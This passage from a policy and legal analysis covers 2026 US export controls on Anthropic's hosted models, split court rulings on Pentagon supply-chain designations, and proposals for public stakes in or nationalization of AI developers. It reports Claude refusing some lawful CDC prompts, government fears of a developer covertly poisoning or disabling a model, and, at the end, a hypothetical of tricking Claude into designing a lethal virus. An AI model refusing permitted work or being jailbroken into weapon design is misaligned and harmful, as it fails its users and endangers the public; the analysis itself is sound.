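Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter. It exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The requirement still applied to Fable 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the original order, the department withdrew the licence requirement.

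For a few days, officials decided which customers could use Anthropic's model. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown reports no letter to that company. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to work with the government on new releases, and the developer called its limited launch a short-term step towards that process. A developer is probably more likely to agree to a voluntary request when the government has just shut down a competitor's models.

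### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A customer of Fable 5 sends requests to computers that Anthropic controls and never receives the weights. The letter nevertheless treated this kind of access as a "release" of controlled technology, which the Commerce Department had never done before.

American export law covers more than shipping goods abroad. Emailing a controlled blueprint to another country is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign engineer in California. In both cases, the recipient gets the controlled information. But in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department concluded that letting a foreigner use software on a remote computer is not an export if the foreigner does not receive the underlying technology or source code. The cloud-computing industry has relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website in June.

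Mayer Brown finds further support for the old interpretation in the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the department authority over remote access. Congress would not need to grant a power that the department already had. This evidence is suggestive, but lawmakers sometimes propose bills just to remove doubt about what existing law covers.

The government can reasonably argue from the purpose of the controls that keeping the weights in Virginia gives little protection if a foreign intelligence service can use the model from its own offices to find flaws in American software. Some answers might also count as exports under the older view. If a model sent a foreign user the controlled design of a missile part, the design would cross the border just as an emailed blueprint does. But only that answer would be the export, so the developer could comply by blocking such answers without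 cutting off everything else.

The letter cited two legal grounds, and neither fit well. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, but the letter did not name any item that Fable or Mythos was necessary to develop, produce or use. The letter also applied to the models themselves, whereas the abandoned diffusion rule of January 2025 had covered only weights.

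The other ground was a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services. But it knows of no earlier case in which the department used the regulation to require licences for all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

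Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Courts generally do not rule on an order that is no longer in effect, so the withdrawal made a ruling unlikely. The department can still send another letter. It could also publish a general control with technical thresholds, so that developers would at least know in advance which abilities concern it.

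The encryption controls of the 1990s left Americans free to use encryption software in the United States, because each user had a copy. Users of a hosted model all depend on the developer's computers, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut Americans off from the models. The order would not have cut off people who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

### Two designations under different laws

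Hegseth excluded Anthropic from military work twice in early March, under separate statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, when it feared that foreign powers could attack the Defense Department through the global supply of computer parts. It covers only the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology more broadly. It includes risks from "any person", and its list of harmful acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate".

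The statutes also send lawsuits to different courts. A company can challenge a § 3252 designation in federal district court, but it must challenge a § 4713 order directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore brought two cases. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. On 25 September, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

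| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last verb in the list of harmful acts | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The government acted on a refusal to accept a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic was entitled to notice first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
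| Effect in early December | Designation void, and wider bans blocked | Exclusion from the department's systems and contracts in force |

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Michael wrote the memorandum that was the only analysis behind the § 3252 designation. He argued that Anthropic's contract terms would give it an "operational veto" and that this alone met the legal definition. Lin disagreed because she read § 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She held that asking questions or being stubborn about a contract does not make a supplier an adversary.

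The government's lawyers then argued that the quarrel had destroyed the department's trust, and that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. The district court found no evidence for this. The lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. They also stopped defending the main concern in the memorandum, that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle.

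That fear shaped the government's case until late March. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk of future updates. Lin took the change as a sign that the government's original reasons were a pretext.

The timing supported the same conclusion. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael's memorandum is dated the following Monday, and the formal decision came on Tuesday. The department's rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but the identical letters he sent to six committees did not discuss any.

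Meanwhile, officials treated Anthropic as an ordinary business partner. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

Lin also struck down Hegseth's order that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute authorized the order, although Hegseth had never withdrawn it. His lawyers asked the court to assume he had not meant what he wrote, but contractors could not safely assume that. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's measures, and the company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue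 if they took full effect.

The First Amendment question was whether officials had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that its speech was a substantial motive for an action severe enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Lin found the motive in the government's own documents. According to the memorandum, the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post.

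The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused its terms. But Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude. According to the district court, the record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. Courts give the government more latitude in responding to speech by its own employees and contractors, because a manager may have to consider what they say. Judge Lin held that this rule did not apply to a measure that reached private business unrelated to the government, and that Anthropic would have won even if it did.

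She also found a violation of due process, the government's constitutional duty to treat people fairly before taking away something they have a legal right to. The designation labeled Anthropic a national security risk and ended its right to compete for contracts, so the government should have told the company about the accusation and let it respond first. A response might have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to reach a deployed copy of Claude.

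Anthropic argued, citing the steel seizure case, that Trump had no authority to order every federal agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin held that the company had not shown this. She blocked agencies from carrying out the order on other grounds, because it was retaliatory and gave Anthropic no hearing. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether a president could order the same boycott for a lawful reason.

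### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, interpreted a broader statute. Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress was concerned with bad motives throughout the definition. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority disagreed, because people can manipulate a thing without meaning harm. Under the majority's reading, the definition depended on what a supplier did to a product, whatever its reasons.

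The majority has a fair textual argument. "Maliciously" qualifies only one item in the list, and the neighboring item, "extract data", does not require malice either. But every software company shapes the design and operation of its own product. If "manipulate" means only that, it covers almost every software company, and the limits on the department's power have to come from elsewhere in the statute, which still requires the department to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

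Katsas saw the risk in how Anthropic trains Claude. The company builds refusals into the model and teaches it general principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The D.C. Circuit noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Anthropic's question about an overseas operation made the department less certain of what the model would do.

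The possibility that a model will refuse a lawful request is a more realistic worry than remote shutdown, a concern the government had abandoned. A model can refuse because its developer trained it to be careful, and no test covers every situation soldiers may meet. But the incidents behind the worry were less alarming than they sound. In one, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The district court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and it found no evidence that the agency was dissatisfied. Anthropic had also confirmed before the designation that it did not object to the military operation.

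Other frontier developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to OpenAI or Google if either had a contract dispute with the department. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) similarly observes that the decision may turn a tool for dealing with hostile suppliers into one used against American companies whose restrictions hinder the government.

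Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Katsas can answer that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in 2010, and that judges should presume the change was deliberate. That answers her point about foreigners better than her point about openness, because a department that knows about a restriction before it buys can test for it, negotiate over it or choose another supplier.

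Katsas's account of training would also weaken the government's position if it again threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. The government's best argument under the Act was that Claude without the contract terms would be the same product. If Anthropic enforces those terms through training, as the D.C. Circuit concluded, deleting them from the contract would not give the department the model it wanted. The government would have to order retraining, and its legal case for that is weaker.

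### Where the courts disagree about the Constitution

The rulings on the two statutes can both be correct, because Anthropic may be a "person" who manipulates its product without being an "adversary" who subverts a military system. But the statutes' different wording cannot explain the constitutional disagreement, because the First and Fifth Amendments apply equally to both designations.

On free speech, the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas concluded that the department excluded Anthropic because the company rejected an essential contract term, not because it favoured more regulation of AI. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this conclusion, because it made designation the penalty for refusing "all lawful uses" and came two days before Amodei's public refusal. But Lin reasoned that signing the contract would not have removed the stated risk, because the government told her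 it feared secret changes to Claude whatever its contractual rights were.

The rulings conflict partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempted boycott, and a failed negotiation over military software does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which the refusal explains much better. Still, the courts cannot both be right about everything, because Lin held that the § 3252 designation was itself retaliation, and Hegseth issued it at the same time as the § 4713 order and over the same dispute.

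Katsas and Lin disagree more sharply over due process. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but the department can postpone both if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. Hegseth declared such an urgency, and Katsas held that it was fair to tell Anthropic promptly and hear its objections afterwards. Lin saw no urgency, because the department decides when to install any new version of Claude. Her view on that point is hard to fault, since the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which it would hardly have done if each day of use were dangerous.

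She also relied on a decision that the appeals court in Washington had issued nine days before hers. The court held that Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, should have had notice and a chance to reply before the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company. Anthropic arguably deserves at least the same protection.

The courts also differed on whether an earlier hearing would have changed anything. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority's view that it "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The district court refused to presume this, since he might have reconsidered with better information. Hegseth's public announcement that his decision was final makes the majority's prediction plausible. But excusing the lack of a hearing on that basis is uncomfortable, because a company would receive less process the more firmly an official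 had prejudged its case.

### What remains in force

Neither judgment cancels the other. The California injunction blocks the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's boycott, so other agencies may buy Claude and military contractors may use it in their private business. The § 4713 exclusion still bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models for government work risk legal trouble and disruption until the company wins.

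Anthropic's flotation in November showed that the exclusion had not ruined the company. This does not show that the original measures were harmless, because the courts had blocked the broadest of them since 26 March, before most customers had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either by the same panel or by all the court's judges (*en banc*). The Vanguard USA reports that Anthropic argued the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The petition also raises the lack of notice, the conflict with the court's earlier due process decisions, and the evidence of retaliation. A week later former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security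 Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That position is hard to reconcile with Henderson's dissent, or with a definition of "manipulate" that covers how every AI company trains its models. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and full courts grant few such requests. As of early December 2026, the court had not announced a decision.

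### Choosing suppliers, halting releases and owning models

Both courts accept that the Department of War may choose its own suppliers. Lin said so in her ruling, and Anthropic offered throughout the negotiations to help the department move to a competitor. The judges disagree on whether the government may also officially declare a company a danger when it will not accept the government's terms. If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, a developer can still refuse the military, but it may also be shut out of all the work that other contractors do for the department.

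The export order gave the government a stronger form of control, since it stopped both models everywhere without a judge's approval. It is unsettled whether the order was legal and whether the government can compel a developer to sell on terms the developer rejects. Officials gained this influence over Claude without claiming title to the model or its weights, so no court has ruled on whether a private company may own a frontier model. Lin, Katsas and Henderson all treated Claude as Anthropic's product and argued only about what the government may do to a supplier that sets conditions on how its product is used.

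## Public ownership, from small stakes to nationalization

A government can go further than export orders and designations and acquire part or all of an AI developer. What it gains depends on whether it gets title to the model, custody of the weights, or the power to decide what the model is used for, and the mildest form of public ownership brings none of these.

| Form | Who has title to the model | Who has custody of the weights | Who decides use |
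|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting stake | The company | The company | The company |
| Golden share | The company | The company | The company, unless the state vetoes a listed decision |
| Contractor-run state facility | The state | The contractor's employees, on state property | The state |
| State-owned company | The company, which the state owns | The company | Managers whom the state can replace |
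| Full seizure | The state | The state, if it finds every copy | The state |

A non-voting stake gives the state a claim on profits. Shareholders don't own the company's property, so a government with a tenth of a developer's stock would not own a tenth of its model.

A golden share is a special share whose holder can veto certain decisions. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, and can use it to block steps such as moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could let officials stop the company from publishing its models' weights. It would not let them order the company to build an autonomous weapon, because a veto can only block the company's decisions.

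The contractor-run facility applies the Pantex arrangement for nuclear warheads to a model and its data centre. A state-owned company, by contrast, has its own management and usually sells to the public. In 2025 the French government replaced the chief executive of Électricité de France, which the state fully owns, after a dispute over electricity prices for industry. Ministers had the final say, but the company's management was able to oppose them first, which a contractor at Pantex could hardly have done.

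The main difference between full seizure and the other forms is that the owners do not consent. The state could then run the business as a state-owned company or hire a contractor to run it.

People use "soft nationalization" for almost everything short of full nationalization. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, a critic of the idea, applies the term to equity stakes and profit-sharing. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* uses it for growing government control over companies that stay private, through reporting rules, classified work and early access to models. A government might own shares in a company without having a say over its models, or be able to stop a model's release without owning any shares.

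### Stakes in American companies since 2025

The federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Earlier administrations also bought shares, notably in banks during the 2008 financial crisis, but Congress had authorized those bank purchases.

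The largest investment is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that Tan had agreed to give the government about 10 per cent of the company in return for up to $8.9 billion from the Commerce Department. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so its stake is close to non-voting.

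The money came from funds Congress had provided to support American chip factories. The legal dispute is over whether the power to give grants includes the power to demand shares in return.

The Pentagon's own investments raise a similar problem. They include $400 million in MP Materials, which mines and processes rare earths, and $1 billion in L3Harris's missile business. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) concludes that these purchases are probably unlawful. The White House budget office had asked Congress for explicit authority to make them, which suggests officials doubted they already had it. Congress did not grant the request, and the department invested anyway.

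One possible basis is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president "make provision" for buying industrial resources, including services. The Pentagon would have to argue that a company performs a service by selling shares to raise money. Even then, the president would have to certify a shortage and notify Congress, and spending above $50 million would normally need its approval. Press found no sign of these steps. The department has also pointed to a fund for strengthening defence suppliers. Congress provided billions of dollars for "investments" through the fund, but in December 2025 it listed the forms that payments from the fund could take, and buying shares was not among them.

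Press acknowledges that the department may have some other authority it has not explained. Companies that lose a bid for a federal contract can challenge the award, so a rival of L3Harris could force an explanation by arguing that the Pentagon had favoured a business it partly owned. If the Pentagon bought shares in OpenAI and then awarded it a contract, Google could make the same complaint. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would give one Pentagon office a clear power to buy shares, with limits on the amounts and industries.

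### Proposals for a share of AI developers

On 5 June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund through which citizens would share in the industry's growth. In early July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting each leading developer give 5 per cent of its equity (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Tech Times described Anthropic as not taking part in the plan, although Thierer cites reports that officials had also held preliminary talks with it.

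A 5 per cent stake in Anthropic would be worth about $108 billion at the company's share price on 4 December. By February, the government had committed only about $10 billion to all its equity stakes, according to a think-tank estimate cited by CBS News. It could hardly acquire a stake that large the way it acquired its stake in Intel, so Altman's idea depends on the companies giving the shares away.

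A donation would also avoid part of the legal dispute, since the government would not need authority to spend money, though Congress would still have to decide who managed the shares and received the dividends. Because a donation would put no public money into the company, it would weaken the objection in Fortune (2026), which called a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That description is fair if the government buys new shares from a struggling developer.

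Companies may have their own reasons to offer the public a small stake. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that it could be political insurance, because it may cost a developer less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. Altman has also entertained a much larger public role. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that he said in March that building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, might have been better as a government project.

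Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants to make large AI companies hand over 50 per cent of their stock to a national fund. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, summarizes his reasons: the public wrote the material on which the models are trained, it should share in the gains, and voting shares would let the government steer the companies' decisions. Only the last reason is about control. A government with half the votes would usually get its way, since no other shareholder would be likely to hold as many. The passive 5 per cent stake that Altman proposes would not give the government that power, so it would not address Thompson's worry about the companies' independent power.

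David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed government stakes and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Trump remained interested, and by late November he was talking about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models. Mint's *Maybe I should do it* quotes him as saying it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the company. He also told CNBC that he would have loved a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. The government holdings CBS News lists include chipmakers, mining companies and a steelmaker, but no frontier AI developer.

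### Early access under the June order

Three days before his remarks about stakes, Trump signed an executive order that creates a voluntary framework for early government access to new models. Under it, a developer can let federal agencies use a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) attributes the order to concern about models with advanced cyber abilities. The developer keeps title and custody of the model and decides when to release it.

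The government tests models against classified benchmarks to decide which ones the order covers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order sets no deadlines for officials to respond and gives developers the results only "as appropriate". A company that disagrees with a decision may never see the evidence it needs to contest it.

The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access and continuous consultation before major launches, even though the order describes participation as voluntary. Such an arrangement could give officials more practical influence over a release than owning shares would.

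### Congress and the word "nationalization"

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a discussion draft of a broad AI law. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reported that she had worked on it with the White House. The draft drew attention because it referred to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

The phrase had already appeared in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy that would, among other tasks, propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Those options could include nationalization. The bill would not authorize anyone to seize a company, and the department would have to bring its recommendations to Congress.

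Another provision in both texts would take effect much sooner and require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that refused could not deploy a model. Under the 2025 bill, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the fine would be at least $1 million a day. The government could therefore obtain a working copy of every American frontier model while the companies kept ownership.

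Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that the department would be a poor custodian. Intruders got into its systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, Russian intelligence breached its business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers broke into a Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. AI companies have security failures too, but a second copy gives thieves another target, however well the first owner guards the original.

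All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, as does the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's July bill to provide federal oversight of frontier AI. Meanwhile, the Washington Examiner reported in October that Trump had announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

The Democrats who will control the new Congress want different things from public ownership. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that they would definitely examine the existing stakes, and some have already asked for documents about the mining investments. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* describes a resolution House progressives drafted in October against rescuing AI companies or their lenders. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*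 reports that Sanders intends to revive a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Companies that break the ban could forfeit the intellectual property and assets involved, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The government could therefore end up owning a banned model without having set out to run an AI business.

### China's steering and India's bargain

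The Chinese state has less need to own AI companies because it can already shape what they do through licensing, security reviews, government purchasing, access to computing power and partnerships with state-owned firms. It also has a reason to hold back, because the leading developers depend on young engineers, open research and commercial competition, and a takeover could drive away the people who made them successful. Many Americans assume that Beijing could take over these companies overnight, which the Cairo Review calls partly true and mostly misleading.

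Chinese law fits this account fairly well. Rules issued in 2023 require developers to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to support state intelligence work. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 protects private companies' property, but it also places the promotion of private business under the Communist Party's leadership. If steering failed, the state could go further under an existing 2010 law on defence mobilization, which lets it requisition civilian resources with compensation.

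The distinction between steering and owning is less clear than The Cairo Review suggests, though. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its directors, which gave the state a voice in the company for very little money. Local government funds have since invested in Zhipu, one of China's best-known model developers. The American proposal for passive 5 per cent stakes would instead give the government larger shareholdings but no say in how the companies are run.

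An essay in The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider formal nationalization only in unusual circumstances, such as a war over Taiwan or a company that became indispensable and resisted guidance. Even then, officials would probably first tighten licences, restrict foreign access to models and give direct instructions. The essay warns that each country may mistake the other's milder measures for military preparation and respond by bringing its own developers closer to the state.

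The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission pays for computing power so that Indian companies can build their own models, and it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to develop one. Kalash cites reports that the state could take a small stake in Sarvam in return. That stake would have a simpler justification than a share of OpenAI, because the public would be getting equity for support it had given the company.

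### Safety, fairness and speed

The economists Taimur Baig, of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued in May 2026 for nationalizing parts of the AI industry. They think that AI, like nuclear technology, is too dangerous to leave to private companies, and that a few firms could turn their economic position into political power. They also believe the public is entitled to a share of the profits because it funded decades of research and created training data. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* sets out their case but rejects most of it.

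These reasons do not all support the same form of ownership. A tax or a non-voting stake would address the complaint about profits. To address safety, the government would need control over dangerous models, which it might get by licensing them. The worry about private political power is a stronger reason to change who runs the companies, although nationalization would move that power to the government and leave it concentrated.

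The Business Times essay replies that "AI" covers too many different things for a single policy. Baig and Annett's case is strongest for the few frontier models that could cause a catastrophe, weaker for chips and data centres, and weakest for the thousands of small firms that build applications on other companies' models. The essay also predicts that bureaucracies, which reward caution, would make frontier models safer but slower to improve. Yet it concludes that the state must "hold the keys" to the few systems capable of a meltdown. That concedes a good deal to Baig and Annett, because somebody has to decide what holding the keys involves.

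Thierer rejects both hard and soft nationalization. He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, and thinks public ownership would make officials choose which firms, technical methods and applications to support. He would rely on broad taxes and general regulations instead. His argument is stronger against a state-run laboratory than against Altman's fund, because a passive stake in every leading developer would not require officials to choose technical methods.

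OODA Loop, a technology and security publication, cites the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning because the agency put weapons ahead of civilian electricity. Someone who wants AI for defence could find the same history encouraging, since the Commission built a large nuclear arsenal, which the government wanted most. The Commission's record is weaker evidence that a public agency could serve millions of customers with different needs, as frontier developers do now.

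There is also a case for waiting until private ownership fails. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, argued that if investors decided these companies were worthless, the government could return them to their original purposes. This would avoid most of the cost of compensation, and a bankrupt company's staff might welcome a new employer. Anthropic's flotation has made this look unlikely in its case. Waiting would also be a poor fit for a government that wanted control of powerful AI, since the companies it could afford would be the ones whose models had disappointed investors.

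### What a seizure would capture

Federal agents could seize a developer's data centres and copy its weights, but the government could not force its researchers to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bars forced labour, and California, where most of the leading developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the researchers left, the government could still run the existing model but might not be able to produce the next one.

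*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, describes how this could happen in an imagined conflict between the government and Anthropic. The government first forces the company to supply an existing model without restrictions, but competitors overtake that model within months. The next model refuses some military tasks because of its training, so the government compels the company to retrain it. The retraining takes twice as long as usual because employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers resign, and the company has to reorganize their teams.

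Investors then realize the state may take what they are paying for. The company can no longer raise enough money for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government guarantees its debts in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff. By the time officials have full control, the company has fallen behind the frontier.

The scenario is invented, and the evidence for it is mixed. jhallard mentions that Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, as of early 2026, had still not caught up with the best American developers. This suggests that a successful team is hard to assemble, but not that one collapses when important people leave. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years after losing the group that founded Anthropic. The departures in jhallard's story might do more damage because the people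 who stayed would be working for an owner they had not chosen.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, lost many of its scientists when the Second World War ended. It recovered and went on to develop far more powerful weapons. But the United States was then the only country with the bomb, so it could tolerate a slow year or two. An AI developer that lost a year would fall behind several competitors, some of them Chinese.

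Contractor management might keep more staff, since they could keep working for a private employer that set their pay. It would not satisfy people who objected to the military work itself. jhallard thinks many of the most valuable researchers are already rich and care more about the purpose of their work than another million dollars.

This advantage may not last. Developers are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard thinks a company that depended on 15 executives and a largely automated laboratory would be much easier to control than one that depended on 200 irreplaceable people. Governments know how to pressure executives. A government that waited might therefore get a working company instead of the damaged one it would get now. For anyone who shares Thompson's fears, waiting is also risky, because a developer whose AI can do its research is closer to the kind of independent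 power he fears.

Whether a seizure succeeds also depends on what the government wants from it. If the aim is to have the best model for the military, the seizure fails if it drives away the researchers. If the aim is to stop a company from building something dangerous, a slower laboratory may be acceptable, or even intended. But the government would then have to stop the other frontier developers too, because researchers who left the seized company could continue the same work elsewhere.

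### Owner, customer and regulator

A state that owns shares in a company it regulates loses money when its rules hurt the share price. If the government held 5 per cent of Anthropic at the 4 December share price, a safety order that lowered the price by a tenth would cost the public about $11 billion. An official might still issue the order but would have a new reason to hesitate. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, made this objection to Trump's plans in July, warning that Washington would turn from a regulator into an investor and that the result would be cronyism (Fortune, 2026).

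Owning shares in a company gives the government a financial reason to favour it over its competitors, whereas taxing profits gives the government an interest in every profitable company. The Commerce Department, for example, supplied the money for the government's Intel stake and also decides which chips Intel's competitors may export. If every leading AI developer gave the government the same percentage of its shares, the government would have less reason to favour one of them, but it would still gain by protecting them all from new competitors and open-weight models.

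CBS News reports that President Trump holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, so a government purchase that raised their price could also make him richer. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

Kalash proposes separating the owner from the regulator. An independent public fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and the ministries that buy or regulate AI would not help run it. Contracts would remain open to competition, and the companies would get no protection from lawsuits, antitrust cases or bankruptcy. These rules would reduce the conflict of interest, though a fall of $11 billion would still matter to the Treasury. They would also prevent the government from using its shares to control the companies, so they would be unacceptable to anyone who wants public ownership in order to direct AI. Schneier on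 Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that any such fund ties the public interest to corporate profits, and looks for other ways to reach Sanders's goals.

A fully state-owned AI developer would still need an outside inspector. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. Critics came to believe it could not do both, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

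The government's own weapons plants stayed largely outside that system. At Rocky Flats, near Denver, the contractor Rockwell made plutonium parts for warheads in a plant that the Department of Energy owned, supervised and relied on for production. In 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to investigate environmental crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million. One part of the government did eventually police another, but only with investigators who did not answer to the Department of Energy. A nationalized AI laboratory would need equally independent inspectors, with clearance to examine its most secret models.

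## Regulating public access to AI as access to a weapon

Nationalizing a developer would change who controls its models but would not settle who else may use them. Smith thinks public access is dangerous whoever owns the company. In Noahpinion, he starts from Amodei's point that large-scale killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have the skill to make a weapon of mass destruction. A disturbed loner can attack a school but probably cannot release a plague. Amodei worried that a model could supply the missing expertise. Smith adds that an AI agent could also do the work. He imagines an angry teenager who tricks Claude into designing a lethal virus and finding a laboratory that will make it and mail him a sample.

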